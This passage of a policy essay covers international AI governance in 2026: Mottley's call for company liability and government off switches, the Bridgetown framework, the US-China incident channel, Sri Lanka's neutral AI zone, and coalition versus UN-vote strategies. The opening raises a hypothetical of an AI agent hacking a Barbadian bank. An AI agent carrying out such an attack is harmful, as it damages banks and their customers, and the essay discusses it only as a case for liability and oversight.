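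Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. An interviewer asked her whether an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and whether her government should have an off switch for the company's models. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, she answered yes to both and said that the power to cut off a product should be a condition of buying it.

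Barbados could already try to require an off switch in its own AI contracts, but those contracts would cover only the systems its government buys. Such a requirement would not stop an attack on a Barbadian bank by an agent running on a server in another country for a customer unknown to Barbados. A claim for damages might discourage later attacks, but Barbados would need a court that could make a foreign company pay, which would require help from the company's home country or a treaty. The Paris Call's sentence on harm across borders points toward a right to such compensation but does not create one.

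Mottley also treated safety and access as one subject. She argued that a country can't protect its people if it can't understand and supervise AI systems. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that she also wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Good evidence supports her first point. According to figures that Gill cited, high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel, said that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A safety test in English may therefore miss failures that affect people in Barbados.

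### What the summit asked for

Guterres, who hosted the summit with Mottley, called on UN members to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, it would have six elements:

- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- basic transparency requirements
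- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- help for every country to put these into practice

He also set governments a target of developing the framework within the next year and backing it with "independent, credible oversight", in the words of The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Starting discussions is a much smaller request than finishing a framework, and a government could welcome the discussions while ignoring the target.

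None of the six elements is described as binding. Gill said before the summit that the framework was neither a treaty nor a regulation, and Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reported that the meeting did not aim for binding rules. Its outcome, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, is a political appeal by the hosts. Guterres wants compatible national approaches rather than a single model. Governments could meet his target and have common tests but no agreed level at which a developer must stop.

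Meeting the one-year target also depends on people who did not set it, including the next Secretary-General. Guterres leaves office at the end of December and said he would recommend that his successor give special attention to controlling AI. The most likely place to take up the framework is the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027. That would leave about two months before the target date, and the United States could ask for a recorded vote.

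Small states were again promised money without a donor. Guterres has proposed a global AI fund, as Guyana and Sierra Leone had wanted, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges. But Berliner Zeitung found no named contributors or firm funding in the declaration. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that several countries could share. This would suit the Caribbean, where few countries could justify a computing centre alone, though someone would still have to pay for the chips and decide whose work ran first.

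### The American and Chinese channel

The United States and China made their own arrangement on AI at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. According to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, it consists of a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported that China's foreign ministry confirmed both parts the next day.

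Trump and Xi did not agree on any limit. Before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi said AI development must always stay under human control. UNN's *China and the US will open an “AI communication channel”* (2026), drawing on AFP, described the visit as more pomp than substance.

Many governments worry that the United States and China will settle the rules for everyone. The two have the means to do so, since most frontier developers are in one country or the other. Neither signed the Finnish and Norwegian call or the Paris Call. So far they have agreed only to talk and to warn each other, and there are no rules for others to accept. For now, small states are more likely to face no limits on AI than limits set by these two countries.

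This could change quickly if a serious accident frightened the American and Chinese governments. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Other states then won changes, including a commitment to pursue nuclear disarmament, but the treaty still allowed some states nuclear weapons and forbade them to others. If the United States and China presented a draft on AI in the same way, small states that had already agreed on what they wanted would be better able to amend it. Small states therefore have a practical reason to work on the Bridgetown framework even while the United States opposes international controls.

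More immediately, other countries may not hear about incidents that affect them. The Paris signers recognised the value of sharing timely information on serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but did not commit to creating one. A small state that wants a warning has more to gain from pressing for such a mechanism than from waiting for the two powers to open theirs to others.

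### Sri Lanka's neutral AI zone

In September 2025 President Anura Kumara Dissanayake of Sri Lanka proposed "a neutral sovereign Artificial Intelligence zone" to the General Assembly. With nearly 22 million people, Sri Lanka is not a small state, but Dissanayake presented it as a small island, and small states might copy its attempt to stay out of the rivalry over AI. The full speech, reproduced in the Embassy of Sri Lanka in Riyadh's *President Addresses 80th Session of UN General Assembly* (2025), mentions the zone in one sentence and does not define it. Two days later, Sri Lanka's Ministry of Foreign Affairs explained in *President Anura Kumara Disanayaka concludes visit to the 80th Session* (2025) that the zone would be in Sri Lanka.

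Within a week, Sri Lanka was seeking investors for the proposal. At a forum in Tokyo, the president's digital adviser, Hans Wijayasuriya, invited Japanese investors to join a neutral data centre for South Asia that would give each country sovereignty over its own data (Daily FT's *Sri Lanka woos Japanese investors for neutral South Asia AI Data Centre*, 2025). The deputy minister for the digital economy, Eranga Weeraratne, also promoted the country's neutrality, saying that "as Sri Lanka is a very much a neutral country," it could become the region's AI hub (Daily Mirror's *Sri Lanka eyes data and AI hub push with hyperscaler backing*).

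At least eight suppliers and investors answered Sri Lanka's first request for information (Fernando, *Sri Lanka pitches itself as a safe AI hub*), but no other government seems to have taken up the zone as a diplomatic proposal. In Sri Lanka, Rohan Samarajiva, chair of the research group LIRNEasia, questioned whether a country with so little public money could afford the infrastructure (LIRNEasia, *Digital Infrastructure Archives*).

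In October 2026 Sri Lanka's government asked China to support a national AI computing centre. The Chinese ambassador offered technical expertise and suggested that Sri Lanka work with the World AI Cooperation Organisation, a Beijing initiative, according to Onlanka's *Sri Lanka seeks China’s support for National AI Computing Centre* (2026). A neutral country can take help from one side if it is equally ready to take it from the other, and Sri Lanka had approached Japan first. But if China supplied the machines and the training, customers worried about Chinese access to their data would have less reason to believe the centre was neutral.

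This kind of neutrality does not indicate how Sri Lanka would vote on a limit. A country that earns money from large data centres would have a reason to resist limits on computing power, or to ask for an exemption. Guyana, a small state, may face the same conflict. At the Assembly in 2025 it called for urgent regulation of AI and announced a very large data centre of its own. But hosting computers that developers need would also give such a country some bargaining power, which few small states now have.

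### What signatures and votes can deliver

| Initiative, 2026 | States | Companies sign | US or China taking part | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish and Norwegian call, September | 32 by late November | No | Neither signed | None |
| US and Chinese channel, September | 2 | No | Both | No limits agreed |
| Paris Call, November | 18 by the summit | Yes | Neither signed | None |
| Bridgetown Call, November | Appeal by the hosts | No | No known commitment from either | None |

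A coalition can include the companies that build frontier models. These companies have no vote at the UN, and an Assembly resolution can address them only through their governments. In Paris, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to build shutdown mechanisms, a promise their governments had not required. Coalitions are also fast. The number of countries in the Paris Call tripled in two weeks, while the UN panel's members were appointed nearly a year and a half after leaders promised to create it. No one can block a coalition either. That same month, Russia stopped the CCW from adopting an agenda, but it could not block a text it had no part in.

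A UN vote reaches governments that would never join such a coalition. When the Assembly votes, each state has to take a position or be recorded as not voting, whereas the roughly 175 countries missing from the Paris Call may have refused, hesitated or never received the text. An Assembly majority can also open treaty negotiations that every state may attend and assign UN staff to support them. Countries that signed the Paris Call can leave without breaking any law, but a Council decision can bind even countries that object to it.

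The coalitions are still far too small to win a contested vote by themselves. The Finnish and Norwegian call and the Paris Call have at most 48 states between them, since at least Finland and Norway are on both lists. If all 193 members voted yes or no, a resolution would need 97 yes votes. Most of the missing votes would have to come from developing countries, for which access to AI matters at least as much as safety, so the sponsors would need to offer money or computing power as well as a text.

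The Netherlands and South Korea have already done this with military AI. Far more states voted for their 2024 resolution than had signed their summits' declarations, but even with a mild text they lost the American vote a year later. Finland, Norway or Barbados could try the same with the Bridgetown framework in 2027, and would have to decide how much of its independent oversight they could keep without losing the majority.
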